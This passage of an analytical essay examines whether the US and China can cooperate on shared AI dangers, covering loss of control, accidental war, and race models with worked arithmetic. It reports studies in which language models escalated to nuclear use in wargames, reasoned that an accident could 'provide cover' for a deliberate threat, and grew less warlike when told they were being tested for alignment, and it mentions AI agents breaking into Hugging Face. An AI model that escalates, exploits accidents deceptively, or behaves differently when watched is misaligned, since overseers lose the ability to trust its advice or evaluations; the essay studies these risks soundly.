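It is also not always clear which danger Chinese officials mean by "loss of control". Chinese writing on AI had no established definition of the term, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University. Framework 2.0 uses the same phrase for the risk that terrorists learn from AI how to make nuclear or biological weapons, which is misuse. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points out that an AI system outside human control would also be outside the Communist Party's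 control. The party might fear a chatbot that criticises it almost as much as an agent that copies itself, while Washington would not consider the chatbot a danger.

### What American officials say

Trump has mostly talked about AI as a contest to win. Before Xi visited Washington in September 2026, Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. He accepted that the authorities could add guardrails but thought "negative forces" were exaggerating risks that might never materialise. DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* notes that he had previously called warnings of catastrophe a "hoax".

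His government is slightly less dismissive than that suggests. Kelly and colleagues cite a *Wall Street Journal* profile of Scott Bessent describing a standing effort within the administration to monitor AI risks, including runaway systems. In Shenzhen in November, Trump told other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but that "we have to watch it", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. In the same speech, he promised to oppose any "globalist regulation" that would stifle AI.

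American states have gone further than the president. California requires developers to report serious incidents, including those that involve loss of control, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. This rule is binding in the state where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. China has relied largely on guidance, even though its leader warns about the danger and the American president plays it down.

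### Is the talk of danger a way to slow a rival?

After meeting Xi in September, Trump said that Beijing wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead, according to Antena 3's *SUA și China nu vor colabora pentru dezvoltarea AI*. Chinese officials have grounds for a similar suspicion. The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI* reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in the week of the Shenzhen summit. A government that openly tries to hold back its rival's AI will have trouble persuading the rival that its safety proposals have a different purpose.

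A warning can be true even if the government giving it has a bad motive. But because motives are suspect, neither government should give much weight to what the other says at summits, where it can issue warnings without giving anything up. What a government asks of its own developers is better evidence, because it bears the burden itself.

By that standard, Chinese concern looks real but limited. Sheehan and Singer concluded that Framework 2.0 was meant mainly for a domestic audience, rather than as diplomacy. Regulators released it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations a week later, and the first version had already led to Chinese technical standards. Sheehan and Singer also judged that Beijing still gave more weight to developing AI than to its risks. American concern also looks limited by this standard, since Trump has asked American companies for voluntary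 commitments and opposed most binding ones.

### What the scientists agreed

Scientists from the two countries have agreed more easily than their governments. Since 2023 the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought senior Chinese and Western researchers together to write joint statements. At the first meeting, near Oxford, participants called for coordinated action to keep uncontrolled AI development from "posing unacceptable risks to humanity", according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. That September, in Venice, they described AI safety as a global public good. Participants at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 again called for red lines, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

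The signatories include winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University signed the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements, and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, who also has a Nobel Prize, signed the last two, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Their agreement is good evidence that fear of losing control is not an American or a Chinese invention. It is weaker evidence that the danger is likely, because scientists who doubt it have little reason to attend the dialogues.

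Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons from 1957, and credits them with helping to bring about several arms control treaties. It is hard to say how much the conferences contributed, but they gave both governments advisers who had already worked through the technical questions together. The AI scientists may be starting to play a similar role. Hinton discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials while in Shanghai in 2025. Zheng Nanning, a Chinese expert who had briefed the party's leadership on AI that April, warned publicly that AI systems could escape control by improving themselves.

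### Why both governments have to believe it

Governments act on the dangers they believe in, so the argument gives a government no reason to cooperate if it does not believe that control of an AI system could fail, even if all three premises are true.

Suppose that in the two-state model a precaution still costs 30, but a system escaping from a careless state would cause each state a loss of 10,000. Government A thinks carelessness brings a 1 in 100 chance of an escape, while Government B thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000. A estimates that its own precaution prevents an expected loss of about 100, so it takes the precaution. B estimates that the precaution prevents an expected loss of only 10, so it doesn't take it, even if it bears A no ill will. If A is right, both states face a 1% chance of disaster because B has misjudged the odds.

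A could offer B something in return for being careful. B thinks being careful would leave it 20 worse off, and A thinks B's care is worth 100 to A. If A gave B a trade concession that each values at 50, both governments would consider themselves better off. So cooperation does not require both to believe in the danger, but this kind is much more fragile. B has a reason to exaggerate its doubts to get a larger concession. Once B has the concession, it also has a reason to skip the precaution, which it considers mostly a waste of money. A would have to inspect B's laboratories to be sure that B was complying, whereas a government that feared its own systems would need much less monitoring.

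The Chinese and US governments also have to believe in roughly the same danger. They could both sign a promise to keep AI under human control while China worried about information it cannot censor and the United States worried about criminals using Chinese models. Each would then keep the part of the promise it cared about and be surprised when the other didn't keep that part.

Beliefs can change, but in the Cold War it often took a scare to change them. An AI agent that spread through several countries and took weeks to remove might convince governments that losing control of AI is a shared danger, as Chernobyl did for reactor accidents. No survivable accident could demonstrate permanent disempowerment in the same way, so governments would have to judge that danger from lesser failures and laboratory tests, which they can interpret very differently. After a year of break-ins by American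 AI agents, Trump had gone from "hoax" to "we have to watch it", but he still expected the United States to do so alone.

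## Can AI start a war that neither side wants?

American and Soviet leaders worried about starting a war by mistake long before anyone worried about runaway AI agents. A nuclear war would devastate both sides whoever started it, and neither could shield itself from the damage or expect to gain from the war. Accidental war therefore comes closer to meeting all the conditions for a shared danger than stray AI agents or escaped systems do. It is less clear how much AI adds to the risk.

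Nobody has reported a military crisis that AI caused. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that no one has yet worked out in enough detail how an AI system's mistake might start or worsen a war. Researchers mostly worry about false warnings, automated systems that react to each other, officers who trust bad advice from machines, and leaders who have less time to think. A real crisis could easily involve several of these at once.

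### False warnings

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in a Soviet bunker and the word "launch" appeared on a screen (World Economic Forum, 2018). The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, was watching for American missiles by satellite. The computer reported one missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the Americans would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new satellite system. Ground radar, a separate system, also showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellite system had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

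Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and the officers above him might have doubted the alarm too. But a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and Soviet leaders were unusually afraid of an American attack.

That fear matters because how much an officer should trust an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. Suppose a warning system detects every real attack but also gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. In a quiet period, the chance of an attack each night might be 1 in 100,000. Over 100,000 nights, the system would give about 100 false alarms and one real one, so an officer who hears an alarm should be about 99% sure that it is false. In a severe crisis, the chance might be 1 in 100. Over 1,000 nights, the system would give about ten real alarms and one false one, so an alarm would be real about 91% of the time.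 An officer who overestimates the chance of an attack will therefore trust the alarm too much.

A second sensor helps a great deal if its faults are unrelated to those of the first. If ground radar also gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000, both systems will give false alarms on the same night only once in a million nights. Even in the quiet period, an alarm from both would be right about 91% of the time.

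AI could make radar a less reliable check on satellite warnings of a nuclear attack. If one AI model interprets the data from both, a single flaw in the model could produce both alarms. Developers also have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train it on, so they have to use simulations, and nobody can be sure how the model would respond to something the simulations left out. On the other hand, a model trained on enough pictures of sunlit clouds might have avoided the false alarm of 1983, when a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches. AI may well reduce the number of false alarms overall, but officers who rarely see one could become less ready to doubt the next.

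### Machines that answer each other

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon sellers asking absurd prices for a textbook about flies. One price eventually reached about $23.7 million. Eisen worked out that both sellers were using software to set their prices. One program set its price slightly below the other seller's, and the other set its price about 27% above the first's. Each rule made some sense by itself, but together they raised both prices by roughly 27% a day until somebody noticed.

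Automated weapons could get into a loop of escalation. Suppose each side's system responds to the other's last action with 10% more force. Each round of replies then multiplies the force by 1.21, and after 24 rounds it is almost 100 times what it was at the start. If officers take an hour over each round, their governments have a day to call each other, but machines that take a second per round would reach the same level of force in 24 seconds.

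This would be inadvertent escalation, since both systems would be working as their designers intended. Neither government could have found the problem by testing its own system, because it arises only when the two systems interact.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* mentions the fear of such "flash wars". The name recalls the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Trading programs had been selling rapidly to one another, and an automatic five-second pause in one important futures market helped stop the fall. No higher authority can impose a pause on rival armed forces, so they would have to agree on one themselves.

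A wargame provides some evidence for this mechanism. RAND, an American research organisation, reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. It also judged that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. But RAND called the study exploratory, and the game can show only what its players and designers thought such systems would do.

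Fighting between machines may also be easier to stop, because nobody has died. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved strikes and then called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The risk is that rivals will act more aggressively toward each other's drones for the same reason, until one side hits something with people in it.

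### Taking the machine's word for it

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery's computer misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men aboard the jet. Ten days later, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of an American navy fighter.

The Tornado's crew died even though people were involved in the decision to fire. A person who has a minute to act and no other source of information will usually do what the screen suggests. Liao told VOA that commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make. An enemy could also exploit this trust. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) describes a scenario in which commanders launch strikes on the advice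 of AI assistants that have received wrong information.

Officers should not always overrule the machine, because people also make mistakes. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Officers need a way to check the machine's advice and enough time to do it. Petrov had a few minutes and his own knowledge of how an attack would probably look.

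### Less time to decide

A missile fired from one continent at another takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15 minutes. AI could leave leaders more of that time to think. If a computer does in one minute the work that used to take analysts ten, a president has nine more minutes to decide how to respond.

A government may prefer to use those minutes to act sooner. According to Liao, China's armed forces want to use AI to gain an advantage by deciding and acting faster than their adversaries. American commanders who expect this have a reason to automate more of their own decisions, and both sides could end up with less time to decide than before. Reassurance might slow the automation if each side automates only because it fears the other will, but not if each would gain from being faster even against a slow opponent.

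AI could also shorten the time leaders have to decide whether to launch, even if it controls no weapons. If it helps one state find the other's missile launchers in satellite images, the other may fear losing its weapons to a surprise attack and prepare to launch them at the first warning. Defense One reports that experts convened by RAND had a similar worry that AI could lead countries to believe their nuclear forces were increasingly vulnerable.

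### India's accidental missile

On 9 March 2022 India launched a missile into Pakistan by accident. It flew for about 124 kilometres through Pakistani airspace and came down near the town of Mian Channu, where it damaged property but killed nobody. Analysts identified it as a BrahMos, a cruise missile that flies at almost three times the speed of sound. Pakistan said the missile had carried no warhead.

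Pakistan's armed forces announced the incident the next day. India admitted it only on 11 March and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. An Indian inquiry later found that officers had not followed standard procedures, and the air force dismissed three of them. So India's first explanation was incomplete even though it had no attack to hide.

The two armies' senior operations officers had shared a hotline for decades, but Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that India did not use it to warn Pakistan. Pakistan publicly asked why India had failed to inform it immediately. Bloomberg's sources also said that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile back but held off because something about the launch seemed wrong. A 2005 agreement required each country to notify the other of ballistic missile tests, but a BrahMos isn't a ballistic missile and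 nobody had planned this launch.

Pakistan's restraint is encouraging, but the border had been fairly quiet since the two armies renewed a ceasefire a year earlier. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days, and Pakistan's prime minister said India had fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani targets. An accidental launch during the fighting would have looked like another attack.

No AI was involved in the 2022 launch, and the Indian air force knew immediately that it had fired a missile. A military that let an AI system control a drone might take longer to find out what the drone had done, as OpenAI did when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

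### Language models in war games

Because real cases are so rare, researchers have used simulations. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had a single language model control all eight imaginary countries in each simulation, which covered 14 days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated to some extent, sometimes suddenly. Most did so even when the scenario began without a conflict. In rare cases, they used nuclear weapons.

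Those models are long out of date, and the behaviour turned out to be easy to change. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment with one small model. When they told it to think about ways to de-escalate before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57%, and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Making its answers less random cut the score by up to 48%. All versions still escalated somewhat over the 14 days.

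In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In 21 games, they played the leaders of two nuclear powers modelled loosely on the Cold War. On each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

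In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, Gemini once and GPT-5.2 twice. Gemini chose it. Payne writes in his main text that a rule simulating accidents pushed GPT-5.2 there from lesser nuclear attacks and threats, but in some footnotes he writes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war. No model ever conceded anything, even when it was losing.

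Under the accident rule, when a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with something one to three steps worse. The game revealed the accident only to the side that had it. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, and models that had one took it into account in their later reasoning. In one game, Claude's reasoning included a concern that its accident had revealed how reluctant it was to escalate on purpose. Models sometimes looked for ways to benefit from an accident, as when Claude reasoned that its own might "provide cover" for a nuclear threat it was about to make on purpose.

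The outcome also depended on which models played each other. In one scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of all-out nuclear attack and ended after 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the same scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. As with the sellers on Amazon, testing one model alone would not have shown how the pair would behave.

GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline. The deadline meant that the losing side would soon have lost for good. It didn't reduce the time to think, so the result doesn't support the worry about shorter decision times. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the others, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

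In a much larger study, nuclear use was rare. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions on nuclear policy. In the questions about crises, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but threatened to use them in 8–22%.

Part of the gap between the two studies comes from different counting methods. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, almost half the games would include at least one. The rest probably comes from the task, since the goal in Payne's games was to win a contest in which the side that escalated further gained ground.

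### What a game can show about an army

A language model's choice to fire a simulated missile is weak evidence of whether a general would fire a real one, because the model has no family in the target area, no staff to argue with and no allies to consult. Payne himself points out that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Many automated military systems, such as those that track missiles by radar, aren't language models.

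The rules of a game can also make nuclear war look sensible. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a game in which launching always won and the enemy could not retaliate. Five launched in nearly every case. This result would be more worrying if launching had made both sides lose.

In a simulated crisis reported in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), human participants as well as models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their study cannot show whether the models it tested are more aggressive than officials would be.

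The studies are better evidence about language models as advisers, which is how armed forces are more likely to use them. The advice is unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked each question about a crisis five times, the model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others, so an officer who asked only once could not tell that the advice varied.

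Details that should be irrelevant can also change the advice. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning Touchent's game, it launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate how willing they would be to start various wars, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding one sentence that told the models he was testing them for alignment with human values lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model became less willing. A defence ministry that tells a model it is being tested for safety may therefore get an adviser that is more warlike in use than in the test.

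### Raising the risk on purpose

In "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling argued that a state can gain by deliberately making war more likely. This contradicts the assumption made so far that both sides want the risk of war to be as low as possible.

Suppose that each side in a dispute would lose 20 by giving way and 1,000 in a war. Neither can credibly threaten to start a war over 20. But one side could do something that creates a 3% chance of war, such as stopping the other's ships. The other side now faces an expected loss of 30 if it holds out, so it would do better to give way. The side that stopped the ships faces the same expected loss, so whoever has more at stake or stronger nerves wins. Kennedy took this kind of risk in October 1962 when he ordered a naval blockade of Cuba.

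If Schelling is right, rivals can use a shared danger against each other and may not want to remove it. A common reply is that this tactic works only with a risk that a state can control and signal, and that a state can do neither with a malfunction.

The Cuban crisis supports the reply. On 27 October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane on a flight from Alaska strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters to protect it. Kennedy had not ordered this and gained nothing from it. Khrushchev wrote to him that the plane could easily have been taken for a nuclear bomber.

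A hidden fault also puts no pressure on either side to back down. Suppose each side would lose 1,000 in a war and 20 by giving way. If a blockade creates a visible 1% chance of war, each expects to lose 10 by holding out, and both may reasonably refuse to give way. If unreliable warning software adds another 4% that neither side knows about, war becomes five times as likely and the expected loss from holding out rises to 50, but neither side gets a better bargain from the added risk.

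However, the reply needs some care, because Schelling described brinkmanship as creating "a risk that one does not completely control". If a state had complete control, its opponent could expect it to stop in time. But the state still needs to control roughly how large the risk is and whether it ends once the opponent gives way, and it can control neither when the risk comes from a malfunction.

Autonomous weapons can let a government raise the risk of war in a way that its rival can see and that it can later reverse. In RAND's wargame, players changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve. A government could similarly announce that its missile defences will now fire without human approval, and promise to restore human control when its rival withdraws. It might still misjudge the risk, since it would not know how often the system makes mistakes.

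Rivals might therefore agree to prevent and explain malfunctions while refusing to limit how they set their weapons in a crisis. Even an agreement about malfunctions could be abused, because a government that thinks an accident has frightened its opponent may prefer not to explain it. In one of Payne's games, Gemini's own accident had made it look reckless, and it planned to use that impression to secure the territory it had gained.

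### What the presidents promised

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China have addressed the subject together twice.

| | Biden and Xi, Lima, 16 November 2024 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
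| **Wording** | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" |
| **What it covers** | The use of nuclear weapons | Military decisions in general, or perhaps only major ones |
| **How it is known** | Written accounts of the meeting from both governments | A television interview with Bessent |

The 2024 promise is narrow and fairly clear. It was also easy to make, since neither government was known to be planning to let a computer make nuclear decisions. It would stop a machine from launching missiles by itself, but it does not cover the quality of the information people receive. For example, the Soviet Union had full human control over its nuclear weapons on the night its warning system gave Petrov a false alarm.

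The 2026 promise is broader and much vaguer. In the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent also said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", but he did not explain which actions are major. Requiring humans to be "involved" is also weaker than requiring them to be in control, and the crew that shot down the British Tornado would have met the weaker requirement.

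According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting reported Xi's general remarks on keeping AI under control, which are not a promise about weapons. It is therefore unclear whether Xi would describe the agreement as Bessent did or consider China bound by it. In 2024, by contrast, both governments published the same sentence, so each could hold the other to it.

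Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved*. Monitoring would be difficult in any case. Inspectors can count missiles, but whether a weapon waits for human approval may depend on a line of code that its owner can quickly change.

Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". That is hard to accept if Liao is right that China plans to win by deciding faster, because asking a human takes time. In a war at sea, a side that waited for an officer's approval might lose ships to an enemy that did not. Both governments will find the promise easiest to keep for nuclear weapons, where having a few more minutes to think matters more than acting first.

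### Talks between the two militaries

American and Chinese officers have meanwhile been discussing more ordinary accidents. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* reports that defence officials from the two countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communications. From 18 to 20 November, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen, officers held maritime safety talks in Shanghai. The American command for the region said the talks focused on reducing "unsafe and unprofessional encounters". These talks resemble the yearly reviews under the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

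The existing safety rules for encounters at sea and in the air assume that each ship or aircraft has a crew that can answer a radio. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone in the South China Sea while the American ship that had launched it was nearby. The Americans asked for it back by radio, but China kept it for five days. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, has proposed building on these rules to cover uncrewed systems. That would be easier than writing a treaty on military AI, since the two navies already agree that they want to avoid collisions. They would still have to decide whom to call when a drone behaves dangerously.

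The two militaries are also working on a memorandum on accident prevention, which Beijing revealed after Xi's visit to Washington in September. They had not finished it by November. The Korea Times reports that progress was slow because officials in the American administration disagreed about it.

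## Why might rivals fail to cooperate even when both would be harmed?

In the two-state model, both governments gave up the same amount to prevent an accident and stood to lose the same amount if one happened, so both gained from mutual care however much they disliked each other. Few real rivals are so evenly matched. A state with less to lose from an accident, or more to give up to prevent one, may turn down an agreement that would leave it better off.

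### Unequal harm and unequal cost

Suppose again that the rivalry weight, r, is 0.5, so each state counts a unit of loss to its rival as half a unit of gain. Care costs each of them 30. If both are careless, A still expects to lose 75, but B now suffers only a share s of whatever A suffers, so it expects to lose 75s. B's payoffs are

both careful: −30 + 0.5 × 30 = −15

both careless: −75s + 0.5 × 75 = 37.5 − 75s.

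B prefers mutual care only if −15 is greater than 37.5 − 75s, which means that its share, s, must be above 0.7. If B cared only about its own losses, a share above 0.4 would be enough. Between 0.4 and 0.7, B refuses an agreement that would reduce its own losses, because the agreement would help A more.

A could pay B to agree. If s is 0.5, mutual care is 15 worse for B than mutual neglect. B values a payment of t at 1.5t, because it gains t and also takes some satisfaction in A's loss. Any payment above 10 would therefore persuade B, and A would pay up to 27.5.

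Now suppose that accidents hurt both states equally again, but care costs A 45 and B only 10. Compared with mutual neglect, mutual care saves A 75 − 45 = 30 and saves B 75 − 10 = 65. A values the deal at 30 − 0.5 × 65 = −2.5, so it refuses, although it would be 30 better off. If B pays A an amount t, A values the deal at

(30 + t) − 0.5 × (65 − t) = −2.5 + 1.5t,

which is positive once t is above about 1.7. B would pay up to 33, so there is plenty of room for a bargain.

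However, A may hold out for much more, because the state that is readier to take precautions has the weaker bargaining position. Being careful burdens B so little that B does slightly better to be careful even if A is careless (−35 instead of −37.5). If A realises this, it can refuse the deal and benefit from B's precautions while taking none itself, and B would then have to pay more than 13.3 to change A's mind.

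Each state also has a reason to exaggerate its costs. If care cost A 40, A would prefer mutual care to mutual neglect even without a payment, but it could claim a cost of 45 to try to get one.

### Cutting safety to win a race

In a race, how much caution hurts a team's chance of winning depends on how close its rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its system has an 80% chance of working and a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

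A team gets 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, so it has no reason to cut safety. At e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.9, the follower could win with a level just under 0.6. Winning would be worth almost 0.6 to the follower, while letting the leader win would be worth only half of 0.9, or 0.45. The leader can prevent this by lowering its safety level to 0.6. The follower could then win only with a level just under 0.3, which would be worth no more to it than letting the leader win.

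In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity (e), up to a maximum of 1. If enmity were 1 in this example, the leader's safety would be 0.3 and the chance of disaster would be 70%, even though the leader never loses its lead.

The danger also depends on what the teams know. The table shows results from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* for two teams whose capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and μ. A higher μ means that capability matters more relative to cutting corners on safety.

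| What each team knows | Risk at e = 1, μ = 2 | Risk at e = 0.5, μ = 2 | Risk at e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability, not even its own** | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| **Only its own capability** | 33% | 19% | 78% |
| **Both capabilities** | 42% | 23% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only when both teams are weak. When both capabilities are known, the leader cuts safety whenever the race is close. Both situations become rarer as μ rises, but close races decline more slowly. This is why Armstrong and colleagues warn that information can increase the danger. The last column shows an exception, when enmity is moderate and skill matters little.

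Governments can't choose to know nothing about their own laboratories, so the useful comparison is between the bottom two rows, and reducing enmity helps in both.

### Luck, replies and hidden progress

In that model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so the better performer is more likely to win but not certain to. In its model, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when a small lead is likely to decide the race. Otherwise public knowledge is safer, because states compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart.

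One of the paper's historical examples shows how secrecy can backfire. In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had about 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Openness can backfire too. The public launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957 led Washington to prioritize its own delayed satellite project. These cases were chosen to illustrate the paper's model, so they don't test it.

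Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered the case where the loser's system can contribute to a disaster, as it can with a shared hazard. Each state's care then reduces only part of the danger, so each state takes less care. If enmity is 0.9 and both systems matter equally, their formula for states that know neither their own capability nor their rival's gives a safety level up to 45% lower than if only the winner's system mattered.

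In both models, states choose their safety once and can't respond to each other. In the model of Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of the firms' top speed, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only while the leading firm is ahead of it. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. If the hazard is the same however far ahead of safety the leader is, there are three cases:

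- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace, and racing is stable.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and restraint are stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable and unconditional racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Between these limits, the situation resembles an assurance game, since each firm will hold back if it expects the other to.

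Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain in this model. A firm that hides its progress for time L can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival finds out. If g is 0.5, six months of secret racing gives it a lead of three months' work at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour letting outside evaluators track what firms are developing internally.

This seems to contradict the warning in *Racing to the Precipice*, but the two models probably describe different stages of a race. When development takes years, each government can respond to what it sees the other doing, so openness discourages cheating. In a final sprint of a few weeks, neither may have time to respond, and learning that the rival is close could lead both to skip their last safety tests. The researchers think their results might apply to the United States and China, but governments also want things other than profit.

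### When safer systems encourage racing

Safety research could make a race more dangerous if it persuades states to take risks they would otherwise have avoided. Suppose a government can deploy a weak version of a technology with a 1% risk of disaster or a powerful version with a 10% risk, and it chooses the weak one. Researchers then reduce the risk of the powerful version to 4%. If the government switches to it, the risk of disaster rises from 1% to 4%. If researchers had reduced the risk to 0.5%, switching would have lowered the risk of disaster.

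*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), found this effect in a model of two states. It also found that safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high, because hostile states may already be using the most dangerous version. A partial improvement is therefore most likely to backfire between rivals still showing some restraint.

Research on car safety suggests that the worry about safety improvements encouraging risk-taking can be exaggerated. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had cancelled out the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Later studies of seat belts mostly found that they saved lives overall. But drivers aren't competing for a prize, so governments in an AI race may respond more strongly to safety improvements than drivers did.

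The kind of safety research also affects whether firms race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms have more reason to race when getting ahead of safety research becomes less deadly. They have more reason to hold back when safety research speeds up, because keeping to a safe pace then means giving up less growth.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Rivals cooperate more easily if they know how much care is enough. Barrett argued in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that if countries know where a catastrophe begins, and avoiding it is well worth the cost, then "nature herself enforces an agreement", because no country wants to be the one that triggers the catastrophe.

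Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this idea with a game that 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played in groups of ten. The researchers didn't tell the students that the game was about climate change. Each student could spend up to €11 on chips for the group. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip earned each member €0.05, but if the group bought too few, every member lost a larger sum.

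Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding. Ten groups played under each of these conditions:

| Chips needed | Loss for each student if the group fell short | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| **150** | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| **150** | Between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| **Between 100 and 200** | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
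| **Between 100 and 200** | Between €10 and €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Groups that knew the threshold nearly always avoided the loss, even if they didn't know how large it would be. In each of the two that failed, one student had bought far fewer chips than pledged. When the threshold was uncertain, all 20 groups suffered the loss, and only four had bought enough chips to have any chance of avoiding it.

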